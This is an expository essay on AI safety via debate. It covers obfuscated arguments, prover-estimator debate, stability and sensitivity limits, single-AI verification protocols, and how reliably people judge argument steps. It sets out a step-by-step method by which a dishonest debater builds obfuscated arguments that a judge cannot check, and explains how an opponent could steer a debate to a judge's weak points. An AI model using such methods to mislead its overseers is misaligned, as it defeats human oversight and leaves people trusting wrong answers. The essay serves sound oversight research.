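A debater has to find a flaw before pointing it out, even if the flaw is easy to describe and the judge would recognise it at once. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a programmer who submits all the code for a task as one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either. Similarly, an obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer that both debaters know contains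 a flaw, but neither can find it.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people could build such arguments in ordinary language. Debaters who knew a good deal of physics argued about difficult physics questions, and online workers who knew little physics judged the debates. Many of the early verdicts were poor, apparently because the workers were inattentive or reasoned badly. The researchers then accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. To keep the debates from turning into disputes about wording, they added a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than a judge and explained what a problem meant without seeing the debate.

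By then they had also changed how the debate moves from one dispute to the next. A debater who wants to choose the next dispute has to give up a small part of their score. If Alice knows which of Bob's claims is false, she can do this several times, because she will win the points back when the debate reaches a claim that the judge can see is false. If Bob disputes a correct argument, he can't find such a claim, so he loses the points he gave up. Barnes explained to Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that someone listening to two physicists accuse each other of mistakes can't tell which accusation to pursue, but the physicists can. The rule makes use of the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is, so it doesn't help if neither debater knows.

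### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for a debater who has to defend an answer that may be false:

1. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the subclaim has enough content to support the answer, if the judge accepts it although it is false.
3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
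4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it.
5. Defend each of these claims in the same way.

After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true or the argument contains so many false assumptions that almost anything would follow from them. The debater doesn't have to know which assumptions are false.

They also give a version in formal logic, which is easy to follow with coins. Suppose F is a false statement, and coins A, B and C lie under cups where nobody has seen them. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Bob defends F with two claims:

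- **(1)** Coin A shows heads.
- **(2)** If coin A shows heads, then F.

If the coin shows heads, (2) is false, and if it shows tails, (1) is false. Alice knows that exactly one claim is wrong but can't say which. If she disputes (1), Bob splits it again:

- **(1.1)** If coin B shows heads, then coin A shows heads.
- **(1.2)** If (1.1) is true, then coin A shows heads.

When (1) is true, both (1.1) and (1.2) are true. When (1) is false, (1.1) is false if coin B shows heads, and (1.2) is false if it shows tails. Bob can split (2) in the same way with coin C. Exactly one of the four claims at the second level is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 levels the tree has about a million leaves, and only one is false. The tree for counting the primes below a million is about the same size, but a debater who knows the true counts can use them to trace a mistake down to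 a leaf, while neither debater here has any information that would lead to the false leaf.

Nobody would believe claim (2) in an ordinary conversation, because a coin has nothing to do with F. The method therefore calls for related subclaims that sound honest.

### The iceberg

One of the physics questions was how the water level changes when floating icebergs melt, each containing something different. An expert can explain in a few sentences what happens when an iceberg contains an air bubble. A floating object displaces its own weight of water. The air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater weighs as much as the iceberg did and fills the space the iceberg took up below the surface. The water level stays the same if the iceberg and the water around it are both fresh.

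In one debate, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the bubble together in one part of the argument, and the ice alone in another. Cross-examination solved that problem by forcing the debater to settle on one meaning, but it didn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano published trees of obfuscated arguments for the iceberg question, a question about a circular train track and another about a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without examining every claim, because at each of the early splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, someone could build a tree like this for every physics question they had studied. A reader noticed that in the argument about the ball, the honest debater gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

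The expert's short explanation doesn't help locate the mistake. Suppose Bob says that a 1,000-tonne iceberg displaces 1,010 tonnes of water, so the water level will fall when it melts. He divides the underwater part into 100 blocks and gives a figure for each. Alice knows that the total must be 1,000 tonnes, but the principle she relies on doesn't give the correct figure for any single block. If each of Bob's figures is 1% too high, she has to persuade the judge that there is a 1% error in a block that neither she nor the judge can measure well.

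The real debates also depended on small differences. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial honest trees for comparison, each with about 30 claims and less than half the argument written out. Where the debaters disagreed about a leaf, the widest gap was between roughly 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. An honest tree for the iceberg question had more than 20 claims and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest side would probably have lost on one of the claims, because its author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it.

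### Why the judge sees the same thing

Suppose that Alice gives a long, correct argument in which one mistake anywhere would ruin the conclusion. Bob says that there must be a mistake but that he can't find it. In another debate, Bob gives an obfuscated argument, and Alice says the same about it. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks that a mistake is too unlikely to matter, and another who thinks there probably is one. The judge can't tell which kind of argument it is by checking a few steps, because each step checked will be right in the correct argument and almost certainly right in the obfuscated one.

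Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Bob's argument isn't why he or anyone else would come to believe the answer, but the same can be true of Alice's. She may have reached her answer by a shortcut based on experience, and then need to construct a longer argument because the judge has no reason to trust the shortcut. Obfuscated arguments are also long and depend on many claims all being true, but many honest arguments are like this too.

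Alice could still win by convincing the judge that Bob would have found any mistake in her argument. To do that, she needs a reason the judge can check. But an expert who has worked on many physics problems might be confident because one approach to a question feels clean and another feels messy, and that confidence is hard to break into steps.

The evidence that this is a general problem is suggestive but limited. Barnes told Filan that her group had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had built a number of these arguments and judged informally that people could get good at making them, but nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that her method might not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. She also thought that the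 honest debaters might have done better with arguments that drew on more independent lines of evidence.

Later experiments on scalable oversight have not settled the matter. Irving replied that they had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, which had discouraged people from studying such arguments in detail. The lack of reports of the problem in those experiments is therefore not much evidence against it.

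### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with a number. RSA-2048 has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. Alice says that it is composite and Bob says that it is prime. The debate could go as follows:

1. Alice runs a primality test, a fast calculation that can show a number to be composite without finding its factors. For example, if an odd number n is prime, 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For RSA-2048 the remainder is different.
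2. She also proves that the test works. Her proof consists of a lemma and an argument that the test is reliable if the lemma is true.
3. Bob picks a number X. He claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors at all (other than itself).
4. Alice knows that Bob is wrong, because of her test. But if she could reliably say which of his claims is false each time he splits one, she could find the factors.
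5. Bob says the same about her proof. Either the lemma is false or the test doesn't follow from it, but he doesn't know which.
6. The debate follows one of Bob's claims down to a single possible factor. He says it doesn't divide RSA-2048, and Alice says that it probably doesn't but might. The judge does the division, and Bob is almost certainly right.

The example needs a small repair. The larger factor is always above the number's square root and the smaller one below it, so Alice can identify a false claim at Bob's first split, whatever X he picks. Her difficulty begins when he splits the range above the square root, because she doesn't know which part contains the larger factor. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about a thousand splits.

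Barnes and Christiano don't believe this case would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and Alice could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in her proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Bob's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that there isn't one, whereas Alice's failure to find a factor would mean little. The judge could even read her whole proof. In his interview, Filan similarly objected that computers can quickly tell whether a number is prime. Barnes agreed that the proof in this case is short, but said that in general either debater can claim to know of a flaw that would take too much computation to find. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

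*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, from 2024, uses the example to measure how much work obfuscation adds. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. If Bob can name the faulty step, Alice only has to explain that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. Now suppose the dishonest side divides the possible factors of a large number into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, but neither debater knows which, so the honest side may have to check them all and lose the saving.

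### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters would not need to search an enormous argument. A model might have concepts that let it solve a problem quickly, even though an explanation in human terms would be exponentially long. The debaters could use those concepts to decide which small part of the explanation to show the judge. This works if the concepts reveal where a mistake is. But a dishonest debater can choose an argument structured quite differently from the concepts, and then knowing that the conclusion is false doesn't help the honest debater find the flaw.

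They concluded that if the debaters have only as much computing power as a fast algorithm, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. The letters stand for Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power, and Arthur, a king who can run a fast algorithm and toss coins. A yes-or-no question belongs to MA if there is a checking procedure for Arthur such that:

- when the answer is "yes", Merlin can write a short text that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3;
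- when the answer is "no", Arthur accepts any text with probability at most 1/3.

Arthur can make the chance of error as small as he likes by repeating the check with new coin tosses. If he never tosses a coin, this is the definition of NP, so MA contains NP, and many theorists expect the two classes to be equal. MA is contained in PSPACE, the class of problems that perfect debaters can settle, and in NEXP, the class they can settle with cross-examination. Theorists expect MA to be much smaller than either. Even MA is only an upper limit for real debaters, since they lack Merlin's power to find the text.

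In practice, someone has to be able to write out the whole argument in terms the judge understands. A reader suggested that both debaters do this at the start, so that each could quote contradictions or unsupported claims from the other's text. The reply was that this is close to how people would probably run debates, but that it works only for arguments short enough to write down. If there is also enough computing power to check every step, both sides can write out their arguments and a model trained to imitate a human judge can look for errors, without an elaborate debate.

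Random checks can save some of this effort if the argument's conclusion holds despite a few mistakes. Suppose a million steps contain one false claim, and it ruins the conclusion. A judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has one chance in a thousand of finding it. But if the conclusion can be wrong only when at least a tenth of the steps are false, 44 random checks have about a 99% chance of exposing a wrong conclusion. Barnes and Christiano therefore expected debate to work for arguments that are small or robust in this way. Such arguments could still be too big for an unaided person to understand, but they might have to be small compared with the computation that went into training the model. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

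Barnes noted in her 2025 comments that a judge can preserve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. But this loses completeness, because the judge also ignores honest arguments that look the same. Later protocols are designed to reduce this loss. Barnes had also told Filan that even a draw is a problem, because debate is useless if a dishonest debater can always force one.

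Amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree can look just like a good one until somebody works through all of it. Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could look either for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or for a way to trust what a model has learned from data without requiring an argument for each conclusion.

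## Arguments that stay sound when some of their steps are wrong

Debaters with limited computing power can find the flaw in a wrong argument if they can work through all of it. When the argument is too long for that, they can still expose a wrong conclusion, provided that the argument can reach one only if many of its steps are wrong. Theorists have designed protocols for both situations since Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments.

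### Working through the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers long calculations that sometimes need a human opinion, such as a literature review in which someone must judge whether each study has an obvious flaw. It models human judgement as an oracle, which answers any question in one step and reveals nothing about how it reached the answer. The debaters predict these answers from what they have learned about people, and only the judge asks real people. Both debaters run the calculation. If they disagree about the result, they compare intermediate states, halving the disputed stretch each time, until one step is left. The judge checks that step and, if it needs a human opinion, asks a person.

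Debaters with unlimited computing power could use the same halving, but here an honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than the calculation takes. Having more doesn't help a dishonest opponent, because the calculation has one correct state at each point and the honest debater knows it. The judge has to read the intermediate states, which may be long. If the rules allow cross-examination, Alice can instead write out every step and Bob can point to a wrong one, so the judge reads very little beyond that step.

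The method also works when Alice has to find the solution herself. She writes down her solution with a full argument for it, and the debate is about whether each step of that argument passes inspection. This covers NP questions in which the checker may consult people. That means every "yes" with an argument that people would accept if they read all of it carefully, as long as the argument's length stays below a fixed power of the question's length.

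Obfuscation doesn't help Alice here, because she has to spell out her argument until a person could check any step, and Bob can then check them all. But a programmer held to this standard would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful AI may do some calculations in a reasonable time even though no write-up of reasonable length would let people check them.

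People also don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version of the protocol treats each answer as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study because of its methods. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If Bob challenges this figure, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

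Small errors in such figures can add up. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 favourable judgements and each is favourable 99.9% of the time, the conclusion follows 37% of the time. At 99.8% it follows only 14% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the final answer's probability changes by less than K times that amount. In this example K would have to be more than 230, and the number of people the judge has to ask grows with K². Even with K = 1, the protocol's constants imply about 20 million human answers, though a more careful analysis could probably reduce that. So the conclusion has to be robust to small errors in human judgement even when the debaters can read the whole argument.

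### Betting on the subclaims

Prover-estimator debate is for arguments that are too long to write out. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false subclaim. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, scores by showing that his figures are wrong. The rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* use a number ρ (rho), which limits how fragile Alice's argument may be:

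1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If it matches Alice's answer, she gets a small opening reward, 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate with d levels of splitting.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims. Another random draw picks one combination, which implies a yes or a no for the original claim.
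4. If Alice said that Bob's earlier figure was too low, she gains on a yes and loses on a no. If she said that it was too high, she gains on a no and loses on a yes. On average she wins the gap between his earlier figure and the one his new probabilities imply, as long as she was right about the direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process with Bob's probability for that subclaim. The stakes in each round are ρ times those in the round before.
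6. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice has to answer at the leaves without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt her answers to the path it has taken.

Suppose Alice defends a false statement F with the coins under cups. She claims that coin A shows heads and that if it does, F is true. Bob knows that F is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one of her two claims is true, with each equally likely. This is consistent with the zero he gave F, because the two claims are never both true in his distribution.

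Alice hasn't seen the coin either, so she can't profit from betting against Bob's 50%. When she splits the claim about the coin, he gives each new subclaim 75%. After 20 levels, he is almost certain that any given leaf is true. He is almost certainly right about the leaf the judge checks, so Alice gains almost nothing. She also missed the opening reward, because she answered "yes" and Bob gave that no chance.

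The theorem about wrong answers generalises this. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who keeps her average score close to the opening reward multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. His computing power must grow in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each step. For 99 subclaims that factor is about 10^89, so the guarantee is useful only for steps with a few subclaims. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because each stage needs the true answers, so training would still have to find a suitable Bob.

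### Stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same rules to cast doubt on a correct argument. Suppose Alice's claim depends on 100 subclaims that are all true and all necessary. Bob says that exactly one of them is false but that he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. Alice knows that every subclaim is true, but she can only bet that one of his 99% figures should be 100%, which earns her a hundredth of the stake.

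The protocol therefore guarantees Alice a win only if her argument is stable. A step is ρ-stable if, for every ε, subanswers that are each wrong with probability at most ε combine into an answer that is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold however the errors depend on each other. In the example above, the conclusion can be certainly wrong when each subanswer is wrong with probability 1%, so 100 is the smallest ρ for which that step is ρ-stable.

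With a stable tree, an honest Alice always picks the subclaim for which Bob's probability is furthest from the truth. Suppose his probability for a claim is off by e. If his new probabilities imply a different probability for that claim, he is penalized for the change. If they don't, stability implies that he is off by at least e/ρ on some subclaim. The error can shrink by a factor of ρ in each round, but the stakes grow by the same factor, and the judge's verdict in the last round exposes any remaining error. Bob does best to be honest from the start, and Alice then gets exactly the opening reward. Her strategy requires her to know the right answer to every subclaim in her tree.

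The 2025 version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 revision, which uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### Losing correct answers without accepting wrong ones

When Bob says "one of these hundred subclaims is false, but I don't know which", he is lying if Alice's argument is correct and telling the truth if it is obfuscated. The scores are nearly the same either way, so the protocol cannot distinguish the two arguments and rejects both. A correct answer therefore loses if all of its arguments are unstable, but a wrong answer still doesn't win, because the theorem that limits Alice's score when she is wrong does not assume stability.

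A developer who doesn't know whether arguments in some field are stable can therefore still use the protocol, though it may reject many correct answers. Rejecting Alice's "yes" doesn't commit the judge to "no", because "no" would need its own stable argument.

The developer can also notice when this happens. An honest Alice with stable arguments earns a known average score. If her average stays below that after training, she either gives wrong answers or lacks stable arguments for the right ones. But the developer can't tell from the average which questions are affected, and the guarantee for trained debaters requires stable arguments on almost all questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right 95% of the time only if her arguments are unstable on at most about one question in 25,600.

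### Choosing which subclaim to check

In 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same stable arguments with simpler rules. Bob only needs to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims, and no longer has to estimate how likely anything is to be true.

Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. A set, or block, of her subanswers is sensitive if reversing all of them would overturn her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a nonnegative weight tᵢ, keeping the total as small as possible while the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. This smallest total is the step's fractional block sensitivity. If Alice's subanswers are right, it equals the smallest ρ for which the step is ρ-stable.

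Bob then picks one subclaim, choosing subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing all her wrong subanswers would overturn it, so they form a sensitive set and their weights add up to at least 1. If the total weight is at most ρ, Bob picks a wrong subanswer with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which ones are wrong.

The whole debate goes as follows:

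1. Alice states an answer, splits it into subclaims and answers each of them. She loses at once if her subanswers don't imply her answer.
2. Bob works out the sensitivity of the step. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random by the rule above, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d levels they reach a leaf, and the judge checks it.

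If Alice's first answer is wrong, the debate stays on a wrong answer at each level with probability at least 1/ρ, unless she has already lost. One run therefore catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. An honest Alice with a stable tree never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. If n is the length of the question, a number of runs proportional to ρ^d log n brings the chance of missing a wrong answer below 1/n^c, for any chosen constant c.

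This guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate limits Alice's score only on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy here, whatever the other debater does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to keep adapting his strategy to hers.

### Ninety-nine papers

Li and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support it, her conclusion can be false only if she is wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so any 17 have a total weight of 1 and all 66 have a total weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a paper she is wrong about.

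If she says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one mistake is enough to overturn her conclusion. Each of the 50 papers then needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50, and Bob may have only a 2% chance of picking the paper she got wrong.

Suppose that each claim about a paper depends on a majority of 99 smaller claims, and each of those on a majority of 99 more, with the same margin each time. This tree has three levels and 970,299 leaves. The judge checks one leaf per run. The last two columns of the table compare the number of runs needed to catch a lie with 99% probability with the number of leaves in the whole tree.

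| Claims in favour | Levels | Lowest chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs needed for 99% | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 1 | 26% | 16 | 99 |
| 66 of 99 | 3 | 1.7% | 268 | 970,299 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 228 | 99 |
| 50 of 99 | 3 | 0.0008% | about 576,000 | 970,299 |

With the wider margin, the judge checks 268 leaves instead of almost a million. Random checks are not worth doing with the narrower margin, because the judge could read only the 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 leaves that Alice's majorities depend on and be certain of the answer.

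The limit on ρ determines how close a vote Alice can rely on. If the limit is 4, she needs at least 66 of the 99 papers. If it is 10, she needs only 55, but a three-level debate with a sensitivity of 10 at each step takes about 4,600 runs.

All these figures assume that the judge never misjudges a leaf. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, an honest Alice has a 93% chance of losing at least one of the 268 runs. The judge would then have to accept a debater who occasionally loses, and would need more runs to tell an honest debater who loses 1% of the time from a liar who loses slightly more often.

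The protocol saves nothing when every subclaim has to be true, as in most mathematical proofs, because the sensitivity of a step then equals the number of its subclaims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the subclaims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would work if all the important questions separated neatly into these two kinds of claim, which the paper presents as an optimistic hope.

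### Human judgement as a black box

Li and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better on the same tree. Suppose that every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that no two leaves ask the same question. To be right with probability 1 − ε, a checker then needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements. This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree, talks to Alice for as long as they like and chooses each question based on earlier answers. For 99% reliability on the three-level tree, the minimum is 58 judgements if each majority is 66 of 99, and 122,500 if it is 50 of 99.

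The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, Alice is right about everything. In the other, people would give the opposite answer at just enough leaves to overturn her conclusion. When the steps are sensitive, many different sets of leaves would be enough. For any plan a checker uses to choose m questions, at least one of these sets has probability at most m/ρ^d of containing a leaf the checker asks about. A checker who never asks about a leaf in that set can't tell the two worlds apart.

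The minimum counts both Bob's predictions of human judgement and the judge's questions. With doubly-efficient debate, the judge would need to ask only one question even for the narrow majorities, but Bob would first have to go through the tree himself.

The proof depends on treating human judgement as a black box. The checker can ask a person a question and hear the answer, but has no access to what produces it. An answer about one leaf therefore gives no information about any other leaf, which is why the second world is possible. If the checker can use the exact rule that determines every answer, the minimum no longer applies.

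The best-known result of this kind is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. A fast judge who tosses coins can check the answer to any question in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover, with no opponent to point out mistakes. The method turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", then "a and b" becomes a × b, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. These formulas also give results for numbers that aren't truth values, such as 5. A prover who lies has to claim a wrong formula, and two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few numbers. The lie therefore shows up at nearly every number the judge might check, so a random choice almost always exposes it.

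Shamir's theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the prover doesn't need this for PSPACE calculations of up to about n^(log n) steps, where n is the length of the question. The prover's work stays below a fixed power of the number of steps, and the judge's work stays below a fixed power of n.

These methods require a formula for every step, including steps that are human opinions. A person judging whether a study is sound can consider whether it was randomised (1) or not (0), but can't say what to conclude from a value of 5. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement in the way these methods require. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in their work on doubly-efficient debate that IP = PSPACE is false for calculations that can consult an arbitrary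 black box. The PCP theorem, which lets a judge test a specially encoded proof by reading three random bits of it, also fails for such calculations. Debate still works with a black box because the opponent, who can also consult it, does the searching.

### Questioning a single AI

A debate needs an opponent who is about as capable as the first debater and has a reason to expose its lies. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) asks whether a judge could manage with one AI even when the calculation consults people. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan had proved in 2025 that this is impossible in general. If one wrong answer from the people consulted can change the result, the judge would have to check all the answers.

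Chen and colleagues therefore consider calculations that are ε-robust, meaning that the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols works like this:

1. The AI runs the calculation and lists every question that called for human judgement, together with the answer. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. After that it can't change the list, but it can reveal any entry and prove that the entry was there from the start.
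2. Using another standard tool of cryptography, the AI proves that the calculation gives the claimed result if it uses the listed answers.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has the AI reveal them, and puts those questions to people.

With ε = 1%, the judge asks 200 questions. If more than 1% of the listed answers are wrong, the chance that none of the 200 questions reveals this is about 13%, and repeating the check lowers that chance. The guarantee holds only if the AI can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are safe against an AI with unlimited computing power. These take the judge more time, and they also require more questions when some questions depend on the answers to others.

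Robustness is closely related to block sensitivity. Li and colleagues point out that an ε-robust calculation, treated as a single step, has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. But robustness is a property of a calculation that everyone agreed on in advance, and it has to hold for every input. In Li and colleagues' setup, Alice can build her tree as she goes along, and the tree only has to be stable for the question at hand.

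It is unclear how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a long legal contract, which is not robust because one bad passage makes the whole contract wrong. They suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers but doesn't help with the contract. If nine people judge each of 100 passages, five wrong answers out of 900 can change the verdict on one passage and therefore on the contract. That is 0.6% of the answers, compared with 1% when one person judges each passage.

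In another of their protocols, the judge needs to ask the oracle only one question, provided the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The protocol uses the same idea as Shamir's proof. The judge compares the AI's answer with the oracle's at a random point, where the two will almost certainly differ if the AI has lied. Any database, such as a copy of the web, can serve as the oracle once somebody has converted it into a polynomial. A person can't serve as the oracle, because the random point usually doesn't correspond to a real question.

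In all these protocols, the judge has a description of the calculation and lacks only the time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open what a judge could do about a task that people don't know how to perform. They also leave to future experiments the questions of which realistic oversight tasks are robust and whether the protocols run efficiently in practice.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends that such experiments give the two models different jobs, take Bob's estimates from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own answers, and update Bob several times for every update to Alice. Li and colleagues mention one large training run with the recursive structure of debate, for the mathematical model DeepSeekMath-V2, in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism. That run did not test whether limiting sensitivity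 helps.

### Correct answers whose every argument is fragile

Alice needs only one usable tree for a correct answer, however many fragile ones there are. If both debaters can work through a complete argument for the answer, she can defend it, even if that argument is fragile. If the complete argument is too long, she needs a stable tree whose subclaims she can answer. A correct answer has no usable tree if its complete arguments are all too long to work through and every way of splitting them is fragile.

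Alice can sometimes defend a weaker answer instead. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the statistical assumption, a limit of ρ = 4 prevents her from arguing that most of them do. But she can argue that at least 34 papers support it (sensitivity 2.9) and that at least 34 do not (sensitivity 3.1). Someone deciding whether to rely on the assumption would probably learn more from hearing that the literature is divided than which side has one more paper.

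A weaker answer isn't enough when the exact one matters. Suppose a chess program correctly rates a complicated position as a forced win for White. White must be able to win against every possible reply by Black, so a step with 30 replies has a sensitivity of 30. Over ten such steps, ρ^d grows to about 590 trillion. Alice could sample games to defend the claim that strong players usually win from this position as White. To defend the claim that the win is forced, she would need a different kind of argument, such as a general principle that covers all of Black's replies at once, and there may not be one.

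## How reliably people and models judge steps and debates

An answer with a short, stable argument can still lose if the judge gets a step wrong. If an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and errors are independent, a judge who assesses each step correctly 99.9% of the time will get them all right only about 37% of the time. To get them all right 95% of the time, the judge could make an error on only about one step in 19,500.

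Errors usually aren't independent. Someone who misunderstands a technical term may misjudge every step that uses it, so mistakes are concentrated in some arguments. Without independence, a judge who is 99.9% reliable on each step could have anywhere from a 0 to 99.9% chance of judging a whole 1,000-step argument correctly. A majority vote of three independent judges on each step would get all 1,000 steps right 99.7% of the time, but three judges who share a misconception do no better than one.

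It also matters which way the judge errs. If every step must pass, a correct argument with 1,000 steps has 1,000 chances to be rejected, and a judge who wrongly rejects even a few in every thousand valid steps will reject most arguments of that length. An argument with one false step gets through if the judge misses that step, and extra length doesn't make that more likely. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which analyses conversations where a person checks one model's claims, therefore bases its guarantees on two separate rates, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

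In a debate, the judge doesn't have to check most of the steps. In a tree with a million leaves, the judge might assess only 20 steps, and at 99.9% reliability would get them all right 98% of the time. But the opponent chooses those steps, so a low average error rate doesn't protect against a dishonest opponent who knows the judge's weaknesses. If the judge would wrongly reject one true leaf in 1,000, that opponent could win at about 1,000 of the tree's leaves and will steer the debate to one of them.

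People often misjudge arguments. The British Psychological Society describes a comparison in which psychologists correctly judged whether arguments were plausible about 80% of the time, and students about 70%. The psychologists were better at recognising an argument's "warrant", the link between a claim and its evidence, which a judge has to assess at each step of a tree. A judge who is right about each step 80% of the time would get all three of three independent steps right only about half the time.

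### Ought's experiment with single steps

Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied factored cognition, tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. They then built an argument for the claim, whether it was true or false. In its largest version, the argument had several subclaims, each with supporting quotations from the review. A second expert who had also read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

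Each participant saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. They estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, or how likely a subclaim was given the quotations. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step in its argument did.

Ought collected 2,722 judgements on arguments for 24 true and 25 false claims about films. Participants who saw a claim with no argument gave a median probability of 50% whether it was true or false, so they weren't relying on what they already knew about the films. With the largest arguments, which averaged 4.2 steps, 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones passed. But Ought chose the rule for combining the judgements afterwards, to suit the data, and the results depended heavily on that rule. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgements on each step and required it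 to exceed 50%, 9 false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step, and on most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

One false claim that passed was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college. But the evidence for that was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the expert arguing against the claim could use only quotations of about 200 characters. The quotations in favour were genuine, so the leaves were true, but the judges still accepted a false conclusion, which violates clause 4 of the weak hypothesis.

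Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None established that the politics was why the reviewer was excited, and the reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked this gap, and the opposing expert could not point it out because no quotation from the review could show that the argument lacked evidence. For eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. Ought suggested letting the opposing expert explain such flaws in their own words and splitting the steps further, but had not yet tried either.

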